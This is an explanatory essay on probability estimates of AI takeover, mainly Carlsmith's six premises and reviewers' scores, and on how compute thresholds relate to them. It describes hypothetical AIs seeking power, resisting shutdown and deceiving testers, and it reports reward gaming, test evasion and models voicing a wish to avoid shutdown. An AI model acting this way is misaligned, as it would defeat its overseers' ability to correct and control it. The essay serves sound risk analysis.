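# Probability decompositions of AI takeover risk and where compute enters them

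## What the estimates multiply together, and what a compute trigger is

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against the intentions of the people who built them, and humans cannot win that control back. Experts disagree widely on whether it could happen. Several authors have estimated its probability by decomposition, which means splitting the event into factors (conditions that would all have to hold), giving each factor a probability, and combining the results. Lawmakers have begun to sort AI models by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to produce a model, and to place extra duties on the developers of the models that use the most. Both practices bear on which models deserve worry, but it is not obvious how closely they are related.

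### The event

The worry about AI takeover begins with how developers train models. They adjust the numbers inside a model until it scores well on some measure, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the measure can miss what they meant. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, recounts how OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. Instead of racing to the finish, the agent went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned the most points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

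An AI is misaligned if its objectives differ from the ones its makers intended. Misalignment becomes a takeover concern when the AI can also plan, meaning that it has a model of the world and picks actions by their expected effect on its objectives. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any objective, so the plans it rates highest will tend to include acquiring them and avoiding correction. Theorists call this instrumental convergence, and it does not require a hostile objective.

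*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is concerned with misaligned power-seeking, in which an AI gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend because of problems with its objectives. Carlsmith uses reactor contamination as a comparison. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up, whereas a capable planner with a conflicting objective would. If misaligned power-seeking went far enough, the result would be disempowerment, the permanent loss of control over the future by roughly all of humanity. Carlsmith gives a separate probability that disempowerment would also be an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

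A society could also gradually hand decisions to AI systems until nobody could take them back, even if no system had worked against its operators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this "passive" loss of control from the "active" kind, and Carlsmith's estimate covers only scenarios that centre on misaligned power-seeking. A low estimate of takeover risk therefore does not mean that AI risk as a whole is low.

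The most important distinction for what follows is between a system's capability, which is what it is able to do, and its disposition, which is what it tends to do when it has the chance. Much of the literature calls disposition "propensity". A locksmith can open every front door in her street, but her skill is a poor guide to whether she will ever open one uninvited. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of the AI model of that name, likewise distinguishes the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them.

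Capability and disposition also differ in how they can be measured. More capability never hurts performance, but a disposition can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth $15 on average and the third only $5, so someone too cautious or too reckless will choose badly even if they can do the arithmetic. The researchers pushed six families of language models towards one extreme or the other on four mild traits, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. The dispositions they estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and dispositions and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. The experiment supports measuring disposition separately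 from capability, but it leaves open whether a tendency to seek power could be measured in the same way.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors that would have to be present for AI systems to escape human control. The systems need sufficient capabilities, they need a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people have to deploy them where they have, or can gain, the opportunity. Call these A, B and C. The chain rule of probability gives the chance that all three hold:

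P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The second and third terms are conditional probabilities. P(B given A) is the probability of B if A is true, and by definition it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). Multiplying it by P(A) therefore gives P(A and B), and the third term extends the product in the same way. The rule does not require the events to be independent.

As an illustration, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures. Sufficiently capable systems exist in 500 of them. In 200 of those 500, the systems have a harmful disposition, and in 100 of those 200, people deploy them with the access they would need. All three factors hold in 100 of the 1,000 futures, or 10%. The chain rule gives the same result, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10.

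Now suppose someone ignores the conditions and estimates the probability of each factor on its own. Capable systems with a harmful disposition exist in 200 of the 1,000 futures, so B gets 0.2. Suppose people also grant that sort of access in 100 of the other 800 futures, in addition to the 100 already counted, so that C gets 0.2 as well. The product is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, a fifth of the right answer. The figure for B already included the doubt about whether capable systems will exist, so multiplying by 0.5 counts that doubt twice.

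The same mistake can also make the estimate too high. Suppose people grant generous access in 800 of the 1,000 futures, but still in only 100 of the 200 where the systems are both capable and badly disposed, because warning signs made some operators hold back. Using the general figure of 0.8 for C then gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, when the correct figure is 0.1.

It is hard to estimate each factor as if the earlier conditions were true. Judging whether companies would deploy a misaligned system means assuming that such systems already exist, are useful and are difficult to correct, and setting aside any doubts about whether that would happen. Carlsmith warns that people may do this badly and so treat the factors as less correlated than they are. If each factor makes the next more likely, the resulting estimate of overall risk is too low.

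Authors choose how many factors to use. Carlsmith uses six. Hadshar sets out the basic argument in four steps: some systems become capable enough, some of those develop misaligned goals, some of those seek power, and their power-seeking leads to a disempowerment that amounts to catastrophe. A perfectly consistent forecaster would get the same total however they divided up the event. In the example, B and C both hold in 100 of the 500 futures with capable systems, so merging them into one factor gives 0.5 × 0.2, which is again 0.10. Real forecasters are less consistent, so the way an author divides up the event can change the total.

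A product of probabilities like this also covers only scenarios in which every condition holds. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that Carlsmith's second premise requires. He therefore treats estimates built on his premises as lower bounds on the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI.

### Whose probabilities they are

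Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI takeover by counting past cases, as an insurer does for house fires. There are no past cases, a permanent loss of control could happen only once, and there is no obvious class of similar events from which to take a rate. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observes that there is little empirical evidence on AI catastrophe and that experts often rely on their best guesses.

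Such a guess is a subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly a person believes something. One can interpret it as a betting price. Someone with a 10% belief regards $10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event occurs. For takeover the bet is only a thought experiment, since the winner would probably be unable to collect. Subjective probabilities should obey the chain rule, which lets us check a person's estimates for consistency. Consistent estimates can still be inaccurate, and two careful people with the same evidence can hold very different ones.

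*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes the practice of estimating these risks as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". Carlsmith calls his own figure "highly-unstable" and offers only a modest defence of giving one. A phrase such as "significant risk" hides what its author believes, while a number for each premise lets readers see where they disagree with the author. That seems a good reason to publish the numbers, but not enough reason to write one into law.

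Splitting the event also helps because evidence may exist for a part when none exists for the whole. Researchers can test whether today's systems copy themselves to other machines or resist shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such results as early evidence about component capabilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Turning a laboratory result into a probability still requires judgement. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". They say this label describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability estimate.

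### Training compute, triggers and how to judge them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Their example is the Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI work, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that rate, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 such chips, and more in practice because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

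This number has practical advantages for a regulator. It is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training from the model's design and the amount of data, and knows it before release, when a rule can still affect what happens. Companies that rent out computing power can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. It also rises with cost, so a rule that covers only very large totals leaves most small firms and university groups alone. Capability tests lack these advantages because they require a finished model and skilled evaluators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, which does not affect a count of operations.

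Compute is a convenient measure, but regulators still rely on developers' own figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has an independent technical means of verifying them. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and favour using it as an initial filter, followed by closer examination.

A compute trigger is a rule that imposes duties on a model or its developer once training compute passes a set number. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing rules of this type attach no duties to inference compute, the computation used to run a model after training.

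Capture and precision describe how well such a filter works. Capture is the share of the total risk that comes from models above the trigger, and precision is the share of models above the trigger that are dangerous. The same two measures apply to a customs office that opens every parcel heavier than 10 kilograms. Weight, like compute, can be known without looking inside.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 100 of 1,000 parcels weigh more than 10 kilograms. Ten of the 1,000 contain contraband, and eight of those ten are heavy. Precision is 8 out of 100, or 8%. Capture is the share of total harm that the rule catches, so it is 80% if every smuggled parcel does equal harm. If each of the two light ones does six times the harm of a heavy one, capture falls to 40%, because the rule catches only 8 of 8 + 12 = 20 units of harm.

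Lowering the limit to 5 kilograms might mean opening 400 parcels and finding nine of the ten. Capture rises to 14 units out of 20, or 70%, while precision drops to 9 in 400, a little over 2%. Heim and Koessler describe the same trade-off for AI, writing that a low threshold may be overinclusive and a high one underinclusive. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that any static compute threshold will cover more models each year, at an accelerating rate. Precision would then fall unless the number of dangerous models grew just as fast.

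We can't directly check whether a trigger has flagged the right AI models, because whether a model is in fact dangerous must itself be estimated. The decompositions are the most explicit attempts to do this. They mostly concern the whole world up to some date, whereas a trigger sorts one model at a time, so joining the two means applying the factors to a single model: whether it can do enough damage, whether it is disposed to, and whether its operators will give it the opportunity. Suppose, in the illustrative figures used earlier, that passing the trigger proved that a model had the capability. The first factor would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the product from 10% to 20%. Any further change would have to come through disposition or deployment. How much a trigger can change the risk estimate therefore depends largely on which factors its compute threshold provides information about.

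## Carlsmith's six premises and where compute appears in them

Carlsmith released his estimate as a draft in April 2021, and a preprint followed in 2022. The estimate runs to 2070, a date he chose because many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether the claims come true. Each of his six probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, so their product is his estimate. In shortened form, with his 2021 numbers, the premises are:

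1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway (40%).
4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
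5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

### What counts as an APS system

APS stands for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, and a system needs all three.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. The system need not match humans at everything, and it can consist of several smaller programs working together. He set this bar low on purpose, and he warns that some systems above it might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. A low bar makes premise 1 easier to satisfy and premise 5 harder, because weaker systems are less likely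 to overpower everybody.

Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose its moves, does this. A thermostat does not, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it chooses what to write to promote some objective.

A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real environment. AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go, plans well but models only the game. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the answers in its plans.

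All three properties describe what a system can do. An APS system can recognize that power would be useful to it, but whether it would seek power against its designers' wishes depends on its disposition, which enters the argument at premise 3.

### Premises 1 and 2: feasibility and incentives

Carlsmith spends little time on premise 1. His 65% is a personal forecast, which he compares with other people's estimates. In a 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra put the probability of a "transformative" AI system by 2070 above 65%. She estimated how much training compute such a system would need and when developers could afford it. In April 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus showed a median of 54% for parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040. In a 2017 survey, experts gave a median probability above 30% or above 50%, depending on the wording of the question, that machines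 could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. They gave only 3% or 10% to the full automation of labour by that year. Carlsmith calls their views inconsistent and advises against giving the survey much weight. None of these milestones is quite the same as an APS system, so the figures support his number only loosely. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but he would find a figure under 10% "weirdly confident".

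For premise 2, Carlsmith assumes that people will want to automate powerful kinds of work and asks whether they will have strong reasons to do it with systems that plan and understand their strategic position. He thinks they will, mainly because such systems are useful. Selling a product, running a series of experiments and winning a military campaign all involve comparing actions by their likely results, and a system that couldn't do this would be of little help.

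Carlsmith gives less weight to two other considerations. The cheapest way to automate many jobs may be to train one general planner and adapt it to each. Planning could also develop unexpectedly, for instance in a system trained only to predict text. He counts both as "incentives". On his usage, if customers will pay for tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would happily buy fireproof ones.

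The remaining 20% covers the possibility that planning and strategic awareness matter less than they seem to. People often argue that a machine will need the same abilities humans use to do a task, and Carlsmith's impression is that such arguments have a poor record. Self-driving cars, for instance, manage with little broad understanding of their surroundings. A company could also divide a chief executive's work among specialised programs. One would propose plans, another would predict the earnings from each, and a third would predict whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. The programs together may amount to an agentic planner, so this arrangement doesn't clearly escape the premise, but it does let humans take over some of the steps and check the rest. Carlsmith says he would be substantially comforted if APS systems proved to have no special usefulness for the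 tasks people care about.

### Why premise 3 compares two difficulties

The full wording of premise 3 uses Carlsmith's term "practically PS-aligned", where PS stands for power-seeking. The term builds on his idea of misaligned behaviour, which is competent pursuit of the wrong objective, much like an employee stealing from the company. If a trading program loses money because it misjudged a share price, its behaviour is not misaligned, because its objective was right.

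Misaligned behaviour does not always involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that manages an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during storms. People could suffer badly, but the AI is not seeking power. It would be if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or if it resisted attempts to disconnect it from the grid.

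A system is fully PS-aligned if it would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input. It is practically PS-aligned if it does not do so on the inputs it will receive, which is a much weaker condition. Carlsmith compares practical PS-alignment to hiring a contractor, Bob, who cares only about his own money. The employer pays him for the work and keeps him away from the company's bank account, and the law discourages theft. Bob's good behaviour depends on these arrangements, which might fail if he became a better hacker or better at avoiding detection, even if his objectives stayed the same.

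Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult. He finds practical PS-alignment harder to judge, because it depends on a system's capabilities and surroundings as well as its objectives.

Premise 3 compares the difficulty of building practically PS-aligned systems with the difficulty of building attractive but misaligned ones, because difficulty alone would not produce a disaster. If nobody could build planes that stayed in the air, people would stay on the ground rather than die in crashes. The danger comes if an unsafe product is much easier to make than a safe one and still looks good enough to use. For example, if a practically PS-aligned system and an attractive but misaligned one each take ten years to build, premise 3 is false, since developers able to make one could make the other. If the misaligned one takes only two years, premise 3 is true, and a developer in a hurry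 has a reason to stop there. Obviously broken systems do not count on either side, because hardly anyone would buy a cleaning robot that killed cats.

Carlsmith's case for a large gap begins with the failures illustrated by the boat race and the coin. Developers usually reward a proxy, which can differ from what they want, and even with a perfect measure, a high score does not reveal what goal a system is pursuing. Using human judges does not always help. In one experiment, researchers used human ratings to train a robotic hand to grasp an object, and it learned to position itself so that it only appeared to the rater to be grasping it.

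Testing may not expose such flaws in a system that can recognise a test. In one simulation, the computer scientist Charles Ofria measured how fast each mutated digital organism copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted those that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment. This behaviour evolved without any planning, and Carlsmith worries that a capable planner could do the same on purpose.

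Hadshar's 2023 review found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but the evidence that they learn the wrong goal from a good measure was sparse and open to interpretation. At that time there was no public example of an AI system engaging in misaligned power-seeking.

A flawed objective becomes dangerous only if it leads to power-seeking, and Carlsmith relies on instrumental convergence for this step. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek. The agents were rewarded only for hiding or finding, but they learned to take control of the blocks and ramps because this helped them win. To the objection that many people show little interest in power, he replies that most people would not devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, the difference being how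 easily they could get the money.

Thorstad (2026) disputes this step in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes it in a form strong enough for the argument from power-seeking. If he is right, flawed objectives would still cause harm, but there would be much less reason to expect a struggle for control, and premises 3 and 4 should have lower probabilities. Carlsmith lists this step among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

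He gives several reasons for not going higher than 40%. Training that selects strongly against visible power-seeking may do much to prevent it. Developers could also build systems with narrow skills, or with short-term objectives that leave little time to benefit from gaining power. A system can deceive people successfully only if it cares about its own deployment, has enough to gain from deception, and escapes notice while people are looking for it. Without such deception, he expects ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems in advance.

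### Premises 4 to 6: from deployment to catastrophe

Premise 4 requires more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, added up over all the systems involved, so many medium-sized failures could satisfy it together. For scale, Carlsmith gives about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, about $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster and about $16 trillion for COVID-19 in the United States. An incident in which a laboratory notices an AI opening an unauthorised account and shuts it down would fall far below the threshold.

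To explain why anyone would release a system they had reason to distrust, Carlsmith imagines scientists who engineer chimpanzees cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory. The chimps will design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment, but would seize power if it brought them more of either. If a new pandemic began, the pressure to use the chimps would be intense. People who refused would also lose elections and market share to those who used them. Each release might add only a little risk, and much of it would fall on others, as with carbon emissions. As more organisations became able to build such systems, the chance that at least one was reckless or overconfident would grow.

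He puts premise 4 at 65%. His doubts are that the systems may lack the capability or the long-term objectives to do so much damage, and that companies and governments have strong motives to prevent it. He also expects "warning shots", meaning early attempts at misaligned power-seeking by systems too weak to succeed, so premise 4 requires that people respond to these inadequately. For example, a developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. More capable systems would also be better at judging which attempts would fail, so warnings might become rarer even if the problem remained.

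Carlsmith gives a 40% probability to premise 5, that misaligned AI systems go on to take control from nearly everyone after causing a trillion dollars of damage. A very harmful incident would probably bring recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. He points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and that people have refrained from cloning humans. These corrections could fail if AI capabilities were rising very quickly, or if the safer systems were so much less capable that whoever used them fell behind. Many misaligned systems could compete with one another and still leave humans without any say, just as chimpanzees have no say among humans even though no single human rules them, so Carlsmith does not assume that one AI takes over the world.

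Carlsmith admits he has thought little about premise 6, which he puts at 95%. The other 5% allows for the possibility that AI systems would create a valuable future without humans in charge, for example because intelligent agents tend to converge on good objectives, though he is sceptical of that. He also thinks people might one day rightly choose to share power with AI systems, but premise 6 concerns a loss of power that nobody chose.

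### The product and how far it moves

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

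Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. The fourth row implies a chance of more than one in eight that misaligned AI systems will cause over $1 trillion of damage by 2070. If APS systems were certain to become feasible, the final figure would be 7.9% (5.1% divided by 0.65).

Some critics think the six-premise estimate commits a multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of getting too low a number by multiplying many hedged probabilities. As a partial check, an appendix to the report gives a version with only three premises, to which Carlsmith assigns 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, which he also rounds to 5%. The shorter version drops the requirement of strong incentives, so it covers every scenario in the longer one and some others. A consistent forecaster would therefore get at least the 5.1% that the longer version gives. The gap is small, but it shows that the estimates are not precise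 to the first decimal place. Carlsmith doubts that the exercise does much to remove bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

When he enters low and high estimates for the premises, the total runs from about 1% to about 40%. In a 2021 comment replying to readers of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that announced his report, he gave the lower end as 0.1%. The product of six probabilities changes a lot when they all shift modestly in the same direction. If every premise had the same probability, 46% each would give about 1%, 61% about 5%, and 86% about 40%. Someone who is a little doubtful of every premise will therefore reach a very different total from someone who is fairly confident of every premise, even if they don't disagree sharply about any one of them.

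Carlsmith's own central estimate moves between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations are most vivid to him. He also tried, "hazily", to allow for two doubts. Detailed pictures of the future like this one usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it, which could make him too worried as well.

Carlsmith treats the product as a lower bound, because some routes to catastrophe fall outside the premises. Besides the system that somebody builds out of curiosity, he mentions misaligned systems that escape from a laboratory even though nobody found them attractive to deploy, and systems that seek power without meeting the APS definition. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for all such cases. In his replies to *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he explained that almost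 any such scenario would satisfy premises 4 to 6, so the incentives and alignment premises are the most likely to be false if a catastrophe still happens. He did not think such scenarios made up more than about half of the risk, which, taken literally, would put the total at no more than about 10%, twice the product.

A year later, in a note dated May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate of the overall risk by 2070 to above 10%. He did not revise the six published probabilities, so readers cannot tell which of them he would have changed. Even at 100%, premise 1 would bring the product only to 7.9%, so the increase probably also came from later premises or from scenarios the premises don't cover. Moderate changes to a few premises would have been enough. For example, raising premise 1 to 85% and premises 3 and 5 to 50% each, with the rest unchanged, gives 10.5%.

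In a later essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith says he has become more worried and now has less trust in his gut, which had been more sceptical than his explicit reasoning. He also points out that a consistent forecaster should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. His own revision from 5% to over 10% was a large change, but one that a consistent forecaster could make.

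The same essay explains why some forecasters should expect their worry to grow at first, and the 2021 numbers fit this pattern. Evidence that confirmed premise 1 would raise the product from 5.1% to 7.9%, and evidence that refuted it would reduce the product to zero. Confirmation has a probability of 65%, and 65% of 7.9% is the original 5.1%. So a person with these numbers should expect, more likely than not, to become more worried as AI improves, even if their original estimate contained no error.

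### Where the report mentions compute

Carlsmith's argument relies on compute most directly at premise 1, through Cotra's forecast. He describes her model as starting from the human brain and extrapolating from "scaling trends", the ways models improve as developers train larger ones with more compute and data. Her forecast is one of several inputs to his 65% estimate, which remains his own judgement. He also notes in his background discussion that neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while modern chips run at about two billion cycles a second. That comparison bears on what machines could do in principle, not on how much compute any particular system would need.

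Carlsmith's chapter on incentives contains no argument from compute. He relies mainly on usefulness, and also on the techniques available to developers and the chance that planning appears as a by-product. The by-product argument comes closest to compute, because he expects planning to arise in "sufficiently optimized" systems, and developers generally use more compute to optimise a system further. He does not make that connection or suggest an amount of compute.

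In Carlsmith's chapter on alignment, compute appears mainly in a list of things a power-seeking AI would want, alongside money, energy and skilled labour. He explains why alignment might be hard by pointing to proxies, training methods that select for behaviour without controlling objectives, the difficulty of understanding the resulting systems, and deception. He does remark that developers can train bigger models without understanding them any better, which suggests that safety knowledge could lag behind as compute grows. But he gives no reason to think that a model just above some compute threshold would be worse aligned than one just below it. Such a threshold would also be a poor match for practical PS-alignment, which can vary while training compute stays the same. For example, a company could run one model with strict monitoring in one setting and none in another, and the model might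 be practically PS-aligned only in the first.

Two early results that Hadshar cites suggest that scale could still affect disposition. In one, larger language models gave more sycophantic answers than smaller ones and more often expressed a desire to gain power and avoid shutdown. In the other, more capable agents strayed further from what their designers wanted than less capable agents given the same badly specified goal. These results make it less safe to assume that disposition is unrelated to scale, but they are a weak basis for assigning a number to premise 3. The first shows that models expressed a desire for power, not that they tried to gain it, and the second compared agents by capability, which training compute measures only roughly.

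Compute plays no role in Carlsmith's chapter on deployment either. The chapter covers apparent usefulness, deception, competition between developers, harms that fall on outsiders, and the growing number of organisations able to build APS systems. He remarks in passing that social responsibility tends to go with access to resources and talent. If so, the developers who can afford the largest training runs may also be more careful than average, which would lower the deployment risk for the models that a compute trigger covers. He offers no evidence for the remark, and his discussion of races between developers suggests the opposite.

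The incentives, alignment and deployment premises together multiply the estimate by 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65, or about 0.21, which lowers it much more than the factor of 0.65 from premise 1. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore low mostly because of premises that he argues for without referring to how much compute went into a system.

Compute appears again under premise 5, where Carlsmith considers how an AI might win or lose a contest with humans. More compute would let a misaligned system run many copies of itself, run faster, and train new AI systems. It might hack, buy, rent or manufacture the hardware, but other users would also want it, factories for advanced chips cost billions of dollars, and somebody may be monitoring the large computing clusters. Running copies takes inference compute and training successors takes training compute, but in both cases the relevant amount is what the system can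 obtain after its release. A regulator cannot determine that amount from the number of operations a developer used to train the original model.

In one respect, higher original training compute would be a reason to worry slightly less about premise 5. Carlsmith notes that if a system was extremely expensive to train, the training needed to improve it further could be more expensive still, though better methods may reduce the cost. A system that took a vast amount of compute to create might therefore have more trouble improving itself in secret than one that took little.

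## The same premises scored by reviewers and superforecasters

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, asked invited reviewers to put their own probabilities on his premises, and later paid for a larger review by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Both groups answered nearly the same questions, so their answers show which premises separate people who worry a great deal about takeover from people who worry very little.

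### The invited reviewers

Each invited reviewer read the report and filled in a questionnaire. According to the instructions in Aschenbrenner's copy, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), reviewers could give short answers, and Carlsmith would see their answers by default. Twelve of the reviews are public, two of them anonymous. The twelve reviewers include philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. An academic economist also reviewed the report but declined to publish the review.

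The report contained Carlsmith's own numbers, which may have pulled the reviewers towards his view. Rohin Shah offers a small check on this in his Alignment Newsletter, where he reports assigning probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's figures. He reached 3%, then about 4% after deciding he had set premise 4 too low. He calls the difference from Carlsmith's 5% tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

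The reviewers' totals run from 0.00002% to over 77%. The highest is from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment, who published his review as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The lowest is from the philosopher David Thorstad. In the table, the "Product" column gives the product of each reviewer's answers, and the last column gives the total the reviewer stated. All figures are percentages.

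| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
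| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 1.7 | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | none | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | none | under 0.001 |
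| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

Soares worked mainly with Carlsmith's three-premise version, giving the premises 85%, 95% and 95%. These multiply to 77%, which he suspects is too low. The table shows his quick answers to all six premises. Most of the chance he gives to survival comes from the possibility that advanced AI arrives later than he expects. He also warns that he is scoring a somewhat scarier class of system than Carlsmith's APS systems, so their estimates may differ partly because they have different systems in mind.

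He thinks things can go wrong even if alignment is not extraordinarily difficult, as long as it takes longer than the gap between the first sufficiently capable system and the moment somebody deploys one. He expects few useful warnings, because he thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would already be close to being able to kill everybody. He also expects people to waste any warnings they get. For example, he counts the coronavirus pandemic as a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he predicted that it would not even end research that makes viruses more dangerous.

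Carlsmith again cited nuclear power, where much smaller disasters had a large effect, but he found the virus research example fairly compelling. He was also considering changing premise 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than his 40% estimate implied.

Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, mostly because he gave 0.1% to premise 3 and 0.5% to premise 5, where Carlsmith gave 40% to each. Those two answers alone reduce the product 32,000-fold. He wanted a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that a loss of human power would be permanent. He has since developed the first objection in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which raises five challenges to mathematical results about power-seeking in agents with a wide variety of goals. One of the two models he examines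 there is by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, so the reviewers at the top and bottom of the table also disagree on that technical question.

Other reviewers reached low totals for different reasons. Aschenbrenner, for example, accepted Carlsmith's numbers for premises 2 to 4 but gave only 25% to premise 1 and 20% to premise 5. He thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless capabilities jumped suddenly or many systems coordinated to deceive their users over a long period. His reasons included control over compute, cybersecurity and help from other AI systems. He gave 50% to premise 6 because he thought the values of systems that escaped correction would probably be only subtly wrong and might even be better than ours.

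Compute bears most directly on premise 1, that APS systems will become feasible by 2070, but a reviewer's probability for this premise is a poor guide to their total. Wallace gave it 10% and the anonymous engineer gave it 90%, yet both ended at about 2%. If the premise were certain, Wallace's total would rise to 17%, the engineer's to 2.5%, and Thorstad's to 0.00003%, so most of the spread between reviewers would remain.

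### The Good Judgment project

The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the superforecaster project in 2022. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the project. According to Open Philanthropy, its contract with Good Judgment Inc., a company that organises superforecasters, was worth $231,000.

Twenty-one superforecasters, some with expertise in AI, reviewed the report. They answered almost the same survey as the invited reviewers, plus a question about whether the product of their six probabilities differed from the figure they would have given directly, and in which direction.

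The superforecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and more superforecasters joined. In May 2023, Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round. The published aggregate for each question is the median of everyone's last forecast.

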